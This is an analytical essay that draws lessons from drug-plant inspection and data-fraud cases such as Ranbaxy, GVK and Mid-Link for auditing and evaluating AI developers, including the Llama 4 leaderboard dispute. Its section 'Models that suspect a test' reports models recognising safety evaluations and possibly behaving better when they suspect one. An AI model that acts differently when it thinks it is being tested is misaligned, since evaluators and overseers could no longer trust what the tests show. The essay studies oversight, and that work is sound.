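
### What an inspector would examine at an AI developer

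A benchmark can mislead in the same way as the clotting test. A model may score well because it has the skill or because its developer trained it on the questions, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. An inspector at the developer's offices could look at how the company produced both the model and the score.

| At a drug plant | At an AI developer | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
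| Batch records and suppliers' papers | Training logs and records of where the data came from | Whether the company trained on test questions or on a rival's answers |
| Laboratory results, including deleted ones | Evaluation logs, including abandoned runs | Whether the company reported only its best results |
| Other products made in the building | Models for internal use or for particular customers | Whether the riskiest model is one that outsiders have never tested |
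| Yield compared with ingredients used | Compute accounts, which show what the company's chips were doing | Whether the company has hidden a training run |
| Interviews with staff | Interviews with staff | Whether people follow the written rules |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors check evaluation logs by rerunning a sample of the company's internal tests to see whether it ran them as described. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor approves the flagship product and misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company. For instance, an internal tool may have wider permissions than the public chatbot, or a customer's version may have weaker safeguards.

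An account of how a company used its chips could reveal models that the company has not mentioned, but only if the account is nearly complete. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it can explain 95% of them, the remaining 3.6 million are still more than the about 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported using to train V3, its main model of late 2024. Some gap is normal because chips break or sit idle, so an inspector would have to find out which chips were really idle.

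Interviews matter because records contain only what somebody wrote down. An insider alerted the FDA to the fraud at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels and rewards for AI staff who report concealment.

They also borrow a rule from financial auditing that resembles the 2012 drug law. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. But an auditor's bad opinion doesn't keep a product off the market, so for the rule to work as it does with drugs, a regulator would have to make market access depend on the opinion.

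### Inspectors who stay

An inspector who visits every four or five years would be of little use at a company that releases a model every few months, so some proposals would place inspectors inside AI companies permanently.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors to each other's leading AI developers to verify an agreement to slow AI development. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and live data on chip use, but could not change anything. They could also use AI agents to search the material for possible violations. The article argues that most of this needs no new technology, because companies already log their experiments and much of what their employees do. Checking the claims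 about one model would require much less access.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise proposes full-time auditors at high-risk organisations. The precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

Resident inspectors would avoid several of the FDA's difficulties. A company can't tidy up for an inspector who is there every day, and a resident has time to follow a suspicion and learn who makes the decisions. The numbers also look manageable, since two residents at each of ten developers would be 20 people, about the size of the FDA's specialist team for foreign drug inspections, although each would need support from experts at home. But the FDA's empty posts in China suggest that filling even 20 positions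 could be hard, and inspectors who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to accuse them. The nuclear inspectors are also Americans working under American law, and it would be much harder to place Chinese inspectors at a company in San Francisco.

AI Frontiers is too confident that inspectors could detect cheating. They would rely on monitoring systems run by the company they were inspecting, and a deceptive company could keep some work off those systems. Even at the second-highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, auditors assume that the monitoring works. Only the highest level is meant to rule out serious deception, and it is not yet feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Whole-lab inspection would still catch careless companies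 and make large deceptions riskier, since more employees would have to keep the secret.

### When the product can leave the building

An AI model is much easier to move than a drug factory, because a company can copy the model's weights onto a few drives or send them across a network. An inspector may therefore find everything in order at one site while an unrestricted copy runs at another.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the parties to an agreement jointly monitor data-centre entrances, and says that jointly monitoring network traffic could reduce the risk of someone moving weights improperly. Monitoring would not help if the company had copied the weights before the inspectors arrived.

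It would be better to track the chips, because a copy of a model does nothing until someone runs it on them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how American export-control officials or accredited auditors could do this. The company would send its documents and the names of its representatives in advance. The inspectors would check the representatives' identities, compare the number of chips and their serial numbers with the company's declaration, and take photographs marked with the time and place. The identity check is included because a defendant in one case posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

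Counting chips works best for detecting large training runs and services with many users. A small group that used a stolen or hidden copy of a model for a few cyberattacks would need so few chips that inspectors would be unlikely to find them.

### Work spread over many sites

A developer may train a model in one country, serve it from several others and rent much of the hardware from cloud companies. Inspectors may therefore see none of the machines at its headquarters, and may see only racks of identical chips if they visit a data centre.

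Inspectors can investigate a company's conduct through its training and evaluation records, which can be searchable from one office even if the computers are on three continents. They need to visit the buildings mainly to check that the records cover all the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which a small staff could do.

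Undeclared clusters are like drug plants that aren't registered with the FDA. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for them in suppliers' records and in satellite images, including infrared images. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its design documents to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. AI Frontiers also suggests using the main chip makers' sales records to compare the chips sold with the chips declared. That should be easier than tracing heparin through thousands of pig farms, because few companies make advanced chips, though smuggled chips would still leave a gap in the count.

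### What inspectors might take home

Drug inspectors see trade secrets, and US law forbids FDA staff to reveal them. A patent may also protect the medicine. AI companies often have no patents on their training methods, and a competitor that learned a method could use it within weeks. An inspector might also see the model's weights or a list of ways around its safeguards. If the inspector works for a rival government, a confidentiality agreement offers little protection, because that government is unlikely to punish its own employee for bringing back something useful.

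AI Frontiers replies that inspection would change little, since employees move between companies and foreign governments can already steal much of what they want. This is the weakest part of its case, because a spy has to find the right files without being caught, whereas a whole-lab inspector would have permission to search all of them. If governments can steal that easily, the sensible response is better security.

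Other proposals would limit what the inspector sees. Brundage and colleagues cite company mergers, where a small "clean team" studies the other side's secrets in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. AI auditors could similarly work on monitored computers at the company's premises, with different people examining different parts of the business. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions, though only on small models not in commercial use.

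*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would have an AI system read the code and report to the inspectors only whether the code broke the rules. The inspectors would then have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give foreign inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive sites and use more automated checks there.

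These limits are more convincing for a narrow inspection than for one of a whole lab. An evaluator checking whether a company left failed safety tests out of its report needs the evaluation logs and a few interviews, but not the training code or the weights. Inspectors trying to rule out a secret training project would need to see almost everything, including what a foreign rival would most like to copy.

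## False data from drug trials and testing laboratories

An FDA investigator who spends a week at a foreign plant sees almost none of the work behind a drug application and has to judge it from records. Regulators therefore set strict rules for record-keeping and punish firms that falsify records, even when nobody has found a defective drug.

### What good records contain

*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes a contract laboratory in New Jersey that follows the rules closely. Its staff write results in black ink, and a second person checks them in red. The laboratory bans correction fluid and keeps all its data, and cancelling a test result triggers an inspection.

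Inspectors want the original record, such as an instrument's printout or the figure a technician wrote down while weighing an animal, because a typed summary may leave something out. The instrument's software should keep an audit trail, which automatically logs every test, change and deletion with the time and the user's name. Every entry also needs an author whom the inspector can question. In a letter to a Chinese laboratory, the FDA (2026) cites US rules that make one study director responsible for each laboratory study and require a quality assurance unit to inspect it. Staff must also record unexpected observations, whether or not they think the product caused them.

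Under these rules, anyone who invents a result must also make the other records agree with it. *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from the inspection centre of China's drug regulator (CFDI), shows how difficult this is. In one study, the tests supposedly ended in July 2010, but the factory certificate for the testing machine was dated March 2011. A hospital employee had filled in storage temperatures from January 2008, seven months before starting work there. In other studies, audit trails showed that staff had changed the computer's clock, saved new tests over old ones, or run more tests than they reported.

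### Ranbaxy and the insider

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and a major supplier of generic medicines to the United States. In August 2004 its head of research learned that a laboratory the company had hired had produced identical results for different patients. He asked Dinesh Thakur, a manager, to check the rest of the company's data.

Thakur's team found fraud in several markets within ten days. According to Eban, Ranbaxy had won approval for 163 products in Brazil since 2000 but had fully and accurately tested only eight of them. Staff told the team that the company sometimes tested the brand-name drug in place of its own copy, and that managers had once left a forged document in a steam room overnight to make it look older. The head of research told a board committee that data had been partly fabricated for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He resigned when the board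 did not act, and Thakur left in April 2005.

That August Thakur wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name. His letter had little detail and nobody answered. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official arranged a call. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced its approval of another Ranbaxy drug, and the official told Thakur that only proof of fraud could reverse the approval.

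Thakur's information still made a large difference, because the inspectors now knew where to look. In December 2004 the FDA had visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, and found nothing wrong. It returned in February 2006. It had given almost three months' notice, and senior managers had stayed at the plant during that time to prepare documents. This time the inspectors found that staff routinely discarded raw data, and that the chambers for testing shelf life were full of samples with no log of what they were or when they had gone in.

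Punishment came slowly. The FDA stopped considering new applications from the plant in 2006 and barred 30 Ranbaxy drugs from import in 2008. On 13 May 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013), from the US health department's inspector general, reports that the company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Prosecutors charged no executives. Thakur received more than $48 million under a US law that gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers.

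### The Application Integrity Policy, step by step

In February 2009, between the import ban and the guilty plea, the FDA used a rarer penalty against the Paonta Sahib plant. The penalty dates from a scandal of the late 1980s, when investigators found that eleven generic-drug companies had falsified data and four FDA employees had taken illegal payments. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) sets out the policy, and its *Application Integrity Policy* gives staff instructions for using it.

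1. FDA staff investigate a suspected wrongful act and work out how many of the firm's applications it may have affected.
2. Officials decide whether there is a pattern or practice of such acts that raises a significant question about the data. An untrue statement can be an omission, but officials must determine that it was material, meaning important to the decision. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, because repeated errors from incompetence also count.
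3. The FDA writes to the firm, and its reviewers stop work on the science in every affected application, including new ones. The order may cover one plant or the whole company.
4. The firm must show that its data are reliable. It hires an outside consultant, whose reports go to the FDA and the firm at the same time. It removes the people involved from any authority over FDA matters, and a senior executive signs a plan to prevent further fraud.
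5. If an application contains fraudulent data, the FDA normally refuses it or withdraws an existing approval, even if the firm offers replacement data. The firm has to start again with a new application, and its chief executive or another top official must certify that it is true.
6. The FDA inspects the firm again. If satisfied, it lifts the order for all the affected applications together.

The third step shifts the burden of proof to the firm, which then has to show the FDA that its application is worth reviewing. Before this step, the FDA has to find something wrong with an application to refuse it.

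The FDA seldom goes this far. Its *Application Integrity Policy List* includes eleven firms, five of them out of business, and the agency has added none since October 2011. Ranbaxy's plant is still on the list, although Sun Pharma bought the company years ago.

### GVK Biosciences

European regulators applied similar reasoning to GVK Biosciences, a contractor in Hyderabad that worked for many drug companies. GVK ran trials of generic medicines, in which volunteers take both the generic and the original drug so that researchers can compare the amounts in their blood. French inspectors visited in May 2014, according to *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues* (Mezher, 2015). FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap* reports that the inspectors found GVK had submitted one person's heart trace as the result for several volunteers.

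A heart trace checks a volunteer's health and is not used to decide whether a generic matches the original. But the manipulation of these traces had gone on for at least five years and involved a number of staff, so the European Medicines Agency doubted all the other data from the site too. The agency's *GVK Biosciences* says that the agency reviewed the medicines studied there, found enough evidence from other sources for about 300, and recommended suspending about 700 others. These figures count each form and strength separately, and the agency's page lists fewer than 65 active ingredients.

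The owners of seven of the medicines asked for another review, and one had its product removed from the list. The European Commission made the decision binding in July 2015. By then the agency had said repeatedly that it had no evidence that the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

### China's order to recheck trial data

On 22 July 2015 China's drug regulator told applicants to check their own trial data for 1,622 pending applications, including whether the figures they had analysed matched the raw data. They had until 25 August to confirm the data or withdraw without penalty (BioCentury's *China FDA says sponsors must verify data in drug applications* (2015)).

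The regulator exempted 193 applications that needed no trial, which left 1,429. By the end of June 2016, companies had withdrawn 1,193 of these, or 83%, and the regulator had rejected another 30 (The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016)).

Asking companies to be honest led relatively few to withdraw applications until they expected an inspection. CFDI reports that by late August 2015 companies had withdrawn only 317 applications and had filed self-examination reports vouching for 1,094. Inspections began in October, and the first rejections followed in November. Companies then withdrew nearly four in five of the applications they had just vouched for. From March 2016 the regulator published lists of the drugs it planned to inspect. A company with a drug on a list had ten working days to withdraw its application, but could not withdraw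 it once it had an inspection date.

The figures do not establish that 80% of Chinese trials were fraudulent, although some newspapers concluded this. A company might withdraw an application because its records were incomplete, or because repeating a trial was safer than defending it. BioSpace's *CFDA Addresses “80% of China Trials Are Based On Fraudulent Data” Story* reports that the regulator had checked 117 of the remaining applications and found 30 deficient, or 26%. That figure probably understates the problem, since the companies with the worst data had the most reason to withdraw before an inspection. The regulator had not yet settled what counted as forgery. It published draft definitions and penalties only in August 2016, according to Ropes & Gray's *China FDA Clarifies Legal Consequences of Clinical Trial Data Inspections* (2016).

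Unlike the FDA, China could also investigate the hospitals and laboratories under its own law, and it opened cases against eleven of them.

### Copied guinea pigs

More recently, the FDA has found false data without on-site inspections. Makers of medical devices pay laboratories to test, often on animals, whether their materials poison cells or irritate skin. In 2024 the FDA warned manufacturers about fabricated results and pointed to "numerous such facilities based in China and India", as In Compliance Magazine reported. That September the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and SDWH in Suzhou, about poor oversight and animal care.

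The FDA's reviewers then compared reports that Mid-Link had produced at different times. They found identical sets of guinea pig weights for different groups on different dates, and cell tests with the same or nearly the same results. If a test uses ten animals and each is equally likely to have any of 50 weights, the chance that a second group matches the first, animal by animal, is 1 in 50¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 million billion. Real guinea pig weights are less evenly spread, but a match would be unlikely under any reasonable assumption.

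A device maker that hired Mid-Link saw only its own report, in which the weights looked normal. The FDA could see the copying because it received reports from many of the laboratory's customers.

On 26 February 2025 the FDA told Mid-Link that it would reject all data from the laboratory's studies until the company had dealt with the problem. It announced the same decision for SDWH that May and for a third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, in June 2026. CCIC Huatongwei's records showed guinea pigs gaining weight at an almost constant rate and mice gaining weight at every weighing, and some of its handwritten observations were photocopies. The company blamed inadequate training and a pathologist who had since resigned. The FDA answered that the study director had signed the records too, and that the laboratory still had to find the cause even though the pathologist had left.

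### A penalty that needs no foreign court

The Ranbaxy prosecution took almost eight years from Thakur's first letter, and it depended on the company's presence in America, where agents could search its New Jersey headquarters and prosecutors could charge its American subsidiary. They could do neither with Mid-Link. But the FDA decided to reject all data from the laboratory only 58 days after its letter setting out the suspicious results.

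The FDA could act quickly because it only had to decide what evidence to accept, and no Chinese court or ministry has a say in that. Mid-Link's customers need American approval, so they have to repeat their tests elsewhere, and Mid-Link loses the business. As with inspections, the penalty works only on firms whose customers want to sell in the regulator's market.

A regulator can also justify disbelieving a laboratory's data more easily than fining the laboratory. In its letter, the FDA did not have to name the person who copied the weights or prove a motive. It wrote that, given the copied results, it had "no reason to believe" any of the laboratory's data.

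### Who pays for disbelief

When the FDA rejects these laboratories' data, much of the harm falls on device makers and patients. The device makers that hired the laboratories may have been honest, and their products now reach patients later. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* acknowledges that rejecting the data may delay new devices and disrupt supplies. It tells manufacturers to verify outside test results themselves, but a manufacturer that has only one report would struggle to notice that a set of weights in it had been copied.

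Regulators therefore make exceptions. In the GVK case, national authorities could keep a medicine on sale if patients had no adequate alternative, and its owner then had 12 months to supply new data. The Application Integrity Policy lets reviewers continue reviewing a product that is medically necessary or has a single supplier. The FDA also exempts some products from import bans. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2025 that the agency had let in at least 150 drugs or ingredients from banned foreign factories to prevent shortages.

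The exceptions are humane, but they weaken the penalty most for the firms whose drugs patients most need. Ranbaxy benefited from a different gap. The 2009 order covered data from one plant, so the company moved planned production of its generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, from India to a factory in the United States. The FDA approved the drug in November 2011, and sales reached $600 million in six months. A year after the approval, Ranbaxy recalled millions of the pills because some contained glass particles. The FDA said the recall was unrelated to how it had approved the drug. That may be true, but Ranbaxy had been able to sell its most valuable product while under the agency's most severe penalty for false data.

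### What counts as false data about a model

An AI developer can mislead an evaluator without inventing data. It can run a test many times and report only the best result, like the laboratories whose audit trails recorded more tests than their reports did. It can train a model on the test questions, which has no close parallel in medicine because a drug does not learn from being tested. Or it can submit a different version from the one it releases, much as Ranbaxy's staff said their company submitted brand-name drugs for testing in place of its own.

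The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that Meta released on 5 April 2025. Meta advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", which the company had tuned for conversation and did not release. People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it wrote differently from the model on the leaderboard. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

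LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom variants and had now released the open version for developers to adapt. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, also denied a rumour that the company had trained on test questions. He said users were reporting mixed quality because some services had not yet set the model up properly.

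Nobody has proved the rumour about test questions, but the evidence of selective reporting is stronger. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues on leaderboard manipulation, which found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun had worked in another part of the company, so his account is weaker evidence than Thakur's documents.

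Meta did disclose that the entry was experimental, which makes the case much milder than Ranbaxy's. People noticed the difference because anyone could download Maverick and compare it with the leaderboard entry. Users of a closed model could not make that comparison, so they would need some technical proof of which version they were talking to.

Evaluators can make such tricks less rewarding by keeping their test questions private, though this may not always help. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers, in which developers learned from their scores what each benchmark rewarded. Hiding the benchmarks' contents narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The result depends on the simulation's simplified developers and customers, and Dave and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis to test.

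### A disbelief rule for evaluators

An AI evaluator could borrow the FDA's approach by having a named executive at the developer sign a statement with each set of results. The executive would specify which version the company tested, how many variants and runs there were, and whether the released model was the same. If the evaluator found a material error or omission, the developer would have 30 days to explain it, the same time the FDA gave the Chinese laboratories.

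If the explanation was inadequate, the evaluator would publish its finding and stop relying on the developer's reassuring results. It could limit this response to one model if the fault was isolated, but should apply it to the whole company if the fault lay in how the company generally ran or reported its tests. If the response covered only one model in that case, the developer could move the work to another team, as Ranbaxy did. The evaluator could still use results that count against the developer, since companies rarely invent those, although claiming that a model is dangerously capable can also help advertise it.

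To regain the evaluator's trust, the developer would have an outside auditor examine its test logs and report to the developer and the evaluator at the same time. The evaluator would then rerun a sample of the tests.

Under such a rule, the Llama 4 leaderboard entry alone would have justified little more than a correction. Proof that Meta routinely chose a different model for each benchmark would have met the higher standard. The FDA similarly instructs its reviewers to handle doubts about a single application through ordinary review, unless the cause affects the whole firm.

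The rule would also give insiders somewhere to take their evidence. Thakur succeeded because he had documents and a regulator that could act on them, and he still waited years. An employee of a Chinese developer who wrote to an American evaluator would take a greater risk, since either government might treat it as espionage. Evaluators should therefore use a tip to decide what to check, as the FDA eventually did with Thakur's, so that they can publish findings that do not depend on the informant.

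### When there are only a few developers

Device makers can replace Mid-Link with another laboratory, and most generic drugs have several manufacturers. But only a few companies build frontier models, and each model has abilities that the others may lack. If an evaluator stopped trusting one of these companies, governments and companies that wanted its model would be under pressure to make an exception, as regulators sometimes do for a sole supplier. If Anthropic had misreported a test, European officials who had spent months seeking access to Mythos would still have been reluctant to turn the model down.

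A more basic weakness is that most AI developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model. An evaluator that disbelieved a developer's evidence would therefore lose information, possibly without hurting the developer. The UK AI Security Institute could also lose access to the company's next model. Disbelief would matter more to developers if something of value depended on the evidence, such as a government contract, an insurance policy or, in the EU, a finding that the developer complies with the AI Act.

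An evaluator with access to the model can rerun the distrusted tests, so people can keep using the model while treating the developer's claims about it as unproven. The evaluator can't check claims about the developer's conduct this way, such as how it chose its training data.

If a government evaluator disbelieves data from a rival country's AI developers, they will suspect it of seeking a trade advantage. The FDA's 51-page letter to Huatongwei is a good model for such an evaluator, because the FDA set out the suspicious patterns and answered the laboratory's explanations one at a time. If the evaluator published its evidence in the same way, outsiders could judge whether it would have reached the same conclusion about a company from its own country.

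### Models that suspect a test

All these methods rely on a complete and honest record of a test also being reliable, which may not be the case with recent models. Neo Research found that some Chinese models can detect safety tests. If a model behaves better when it detects one, its developer could report every run truthfully and still mislead the evaluator.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic found in its own tests that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

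A model may consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, so the 96% does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour. But in 100 such cases, evaluators would have only about four in which the model did not raise the possibility, far too few to compare with the rest or to estimate how often it misbehaves. Even in those four, the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

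When an AI model behaves better because it recognises a test, the nearest parallel in drug regulation is a factory where staff clean up because they know inspectors are coming. Regulators respond with surprise visits, and they can punish a manager who hides records. An evaluator can try to make tests harder to tell from ordinary use, but distrusting the developer would achieve little if the developer has hidden nothing. It would be more useful to require developers to report, with every result on a model's behaviour, how often the model said it suspected a test. Readers could then give less weight to good conduct in tests that the model appeared to recognise.

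## The US–EU agreement to accept each other's inspections

American and European regulators used to inspect some of the same drug plants in the same year, even plants with good records. They now mostly accept each other's inspections, which leaves them more time to inspect plants elsewhere. AI evaluators are short of staff too, and some proposals would have them share test results.

### From 1998 to 2019

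The US and EU first agreed to accept each other's inspections in 1998, in a trade agreement that also covered goods such as telecoms equipment and pleasure boats. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) describes the plan for medicines, which gave the FDA three years from 1 December 1998 to decide whether inspectors in the 15 countries then in the EU worked to a standard equivalent to its own. The agreement listed about 30 criteria, but eight months later the FDA still had not worked out how to apply them. It expected the work to cost about $10 million and take 125 staff-years. The two sides also defined good manufacturing practice (GMP) differently, so the agreement included both definitions.

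The part on medicines never fully came into use. According to PharmTech, commercial confidentiality was one of the main obstacles. Inspection reports can contain trade secrets, and the FDA could not freely pass these to a foreign government. The 2012 law that penalised obstructed inspections also let the FDA share such secrets without the firm's consent if the other government could protect them, and it authorised the agency to recognise foreign inspections.

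A new annex with deadlines replaced the old one in 2017, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017). The EU had to finish assessing the FDA by 1 July 2017. Recognition would start on 1 November if the FDA had assessed at least eight national authorities by then, and the annex would lapse on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had not assessed them all. Recognition started on time. The FDA approved the last authority, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

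The FDA limited its recognition of some authorities to certain kinds of plant. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* notes that Slovakia's recognition for human medicines covers only plants that make a single, chemically synthesised active ingredient for drugs taken by mouth. Malta's recognition excludes sterile drugs. AI evaluators could limit recognition similarly, for instance by accepting a partner's chemistry tests but not its cyber tests.

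### How each side judged the other's inspectors

The FDA looked for authorities that were "capable" and the EU for ones that were "equivalent", but neither side required identical procedures. Both used the same seven criteria. An authority needed the legal power to inspect, a way of managing conflicts of interest, the ability to assess risks, proper oversight of its plants, enough resources, trained inspectors, and the means to act against bad medicines.

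The EU already audited its members' authorities, and in 2014 it invited the FDA to watch. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains that the auditors used 78 indicators and went along on inspections of drug plants. Each authority then sent the FDA:

- the audit report, including the full report of the inspection that the auditors had observed
- other inspection reports, to make four in all
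- the training files of the inspectors who had carried out those inspections
- its written procedures for training inspectors and finalising reports
- a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest
- a list of the plants it oversaw.

Two FDA teams did the assessments and had 70 days for each, starting when they received the translated documents. The EU had to assess only the FDA, which it did by auditing the agency and comparing American law with its own.

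Watching an inspection shows whether inspectors notice problems, which reading their written procedures cannot show. But the FDA got three months' notice of each audit it observed, so the authority had time to prepare, much like a foreign plant expecting an FDA inspection. The other inspection reports were useful for checking how the authority's staff worked when nobody was watching. To keep its recognition, an authority must be audited again every five or six years, and the FDA may observe those audits too.

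### What the two sides accept

Under the annex, accepting a report means relying on its factual findings. If French inspectors report a dirty filling line at a plant near Lyon, the FDA will normally accept that the line was dirty. It then decides for itself whether to send a warning letter or stop the plant's drugs at the border. European regulators may issue a statement of non-compliance, which takes the plant's products off the European market, but the FDA doesn't have to do the same.

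The agreement covers routine inspections of plants whose products are already on the market. The FDA and its European counterparts still decide separately whether a medicine works and is safe enough to sell, and the FDA may still inspect a plant itself before it approves a new drug. The agreement still excludes human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. Veterinary medicines were added in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities in May 2026.

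Each side also kept the right not to rely on the other's inspections in some cases. It can reject a report that contains inconsistencies if it gives its reasons, ask the other side to inspect a plant again, or suspend its recognition of an authority. It can also inspect any plant in the other's territory itself if it gives notice and lets the local authority join, though the annex says such inspections should be the exception.

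### Inspections avoided

*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU by December 2019 after reading European reports. According to GAO, the FDA used European reports in place of about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal 2019 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023. The later figure equals nearly a fifth of the inspections the FDA carried out itself that year. For fiscal 2025 the FDA reports 393 recognised inspections, 368 in the EU and 25 in Britain, which now has its own agreement. That count includes animal drugs and biological products, so comparing it with the earlier figures may overstate the growth.

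The effect is visible in individual countries. The FDA recognised Germany in June 2019, and its inspections there fell 71%, from 69 in fiscal 2019 to 20 in fiscal 2023, compared with a 36% fall across all foreign countries. In Switzerland, whose agreement dates only from 2023, FDA inspections rose from 29 to 37.

Some FDA inspections in Europe are hard to avoid. The FDA prefers to inspect a site itself when a confidential informant has reported a problem or when a case may end in court. It also may have no European drug inspection to rely on for sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste, which are drugs under American law but cosmetics under European law.

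It is less clear whether the time saved went to riskier plants. FDA inspections in India and China also fell between 2019 and 2023, although they might have fallen further without the agreement. The FDA's foreign inspections for drug quality hardly changed after that, from 540 in fiscal 2024 to 546 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The figures also don't show whether patients are safer. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed such agreements around the world at the FDA's request and found surprisingly little data on how well they work.

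### The plants outside the agreement

India and China have nearly 40% of the foreign plants that supply the American market, and neither country has a recognition agreement with the FDA. According to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*, 98% of firms inspected in Europe in fiscal 2024 had acceptable results, compared with 93% in China, 92% in the United States and 87% in India. These figures are only a rough guide to quality, because the FDA chooses many plants that it suspects have a problem, and Chinese plants usually know about inspections in advance. Still, Indian firms failed more than six times as often as European ones, so the agreement saves the most work in the region where inspectors find problems least often.

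This is probably unavoidable. The FDA accepts a foreign authority's inspection reports only after examining how that authority works, and authorities with similar laws and a long history of cooperation pass this review most easily. Even so, the United States and the EU took more than 20 years to move from their first agreement to full recognition of each other's inspections for human medicines.

The two sides could help each other more by sharing reports on plants outside the US and EU. The annex allows this but doesn't require it. When the pandemic stopped travel, the FDA began to accept European inspections of plants in places such as India and China. It used about 30 in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five in fiscal 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less and wrote fewer reports. It lists none for India or China in fiscal 2025. The EU moved more slowly. Since October 2025, its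 national authorities have been able to decide case by case whether to postpone an inspection outside the EU if the FDA has already visited the plant.

### The network of AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could one day run a similar scheme for AI. Britain's AISI describes the network in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the new network as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right, with no formal procedure for making decisions.

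Members have tested models together. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in set-up changed the results. In a second exercise, covering ten languages, members found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. In a third, in 2025, they tried out ways of testing agents, focusing more on the methods than on the models' scores.

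The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The document advises outside evaluators on how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and bring out a model's full ability, and on what to log. The next guidance will focus on agents.

Sharing the tests themselves is harder. In a post for the network, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. Keeping this material out of publications is sensible, but an institute that can't see a partner's questions can't judge whether the questions were good. Recognition would therefore need a confidential channel like the one the FDA built for trade secrets.

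### Method, measurement and verdict

"Mutual recognition" of AI tests could mean that institutes accept each other's methods, measurements or verdicts. These are very different commitments.

| What one body accepts from another | Drug plants, under the US–EU agreement | AI models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method: how to inspect or test | Yes, after an assessment; procedures may differ | Partly, through shared guidance |
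| Measurement: what the inspector or tester found | Yes, with the right to object | No standing arrangement |
| Verdict: whether the plant or model is acceptable | No | No |

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came close to a shared measurement, but because both institutes worked on it, neither had to accept work it had no part in. An institute can rely on another's report without an agreement if the reliance is one-way.

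An AI agreement like the one for drugs would cover measurements. Japan's institute, for example, could accept a British finding on how far a closed American model got in a simulated network, then decide for itself what to tell Japanese companies. This would help most when a developer has given only one institute access.

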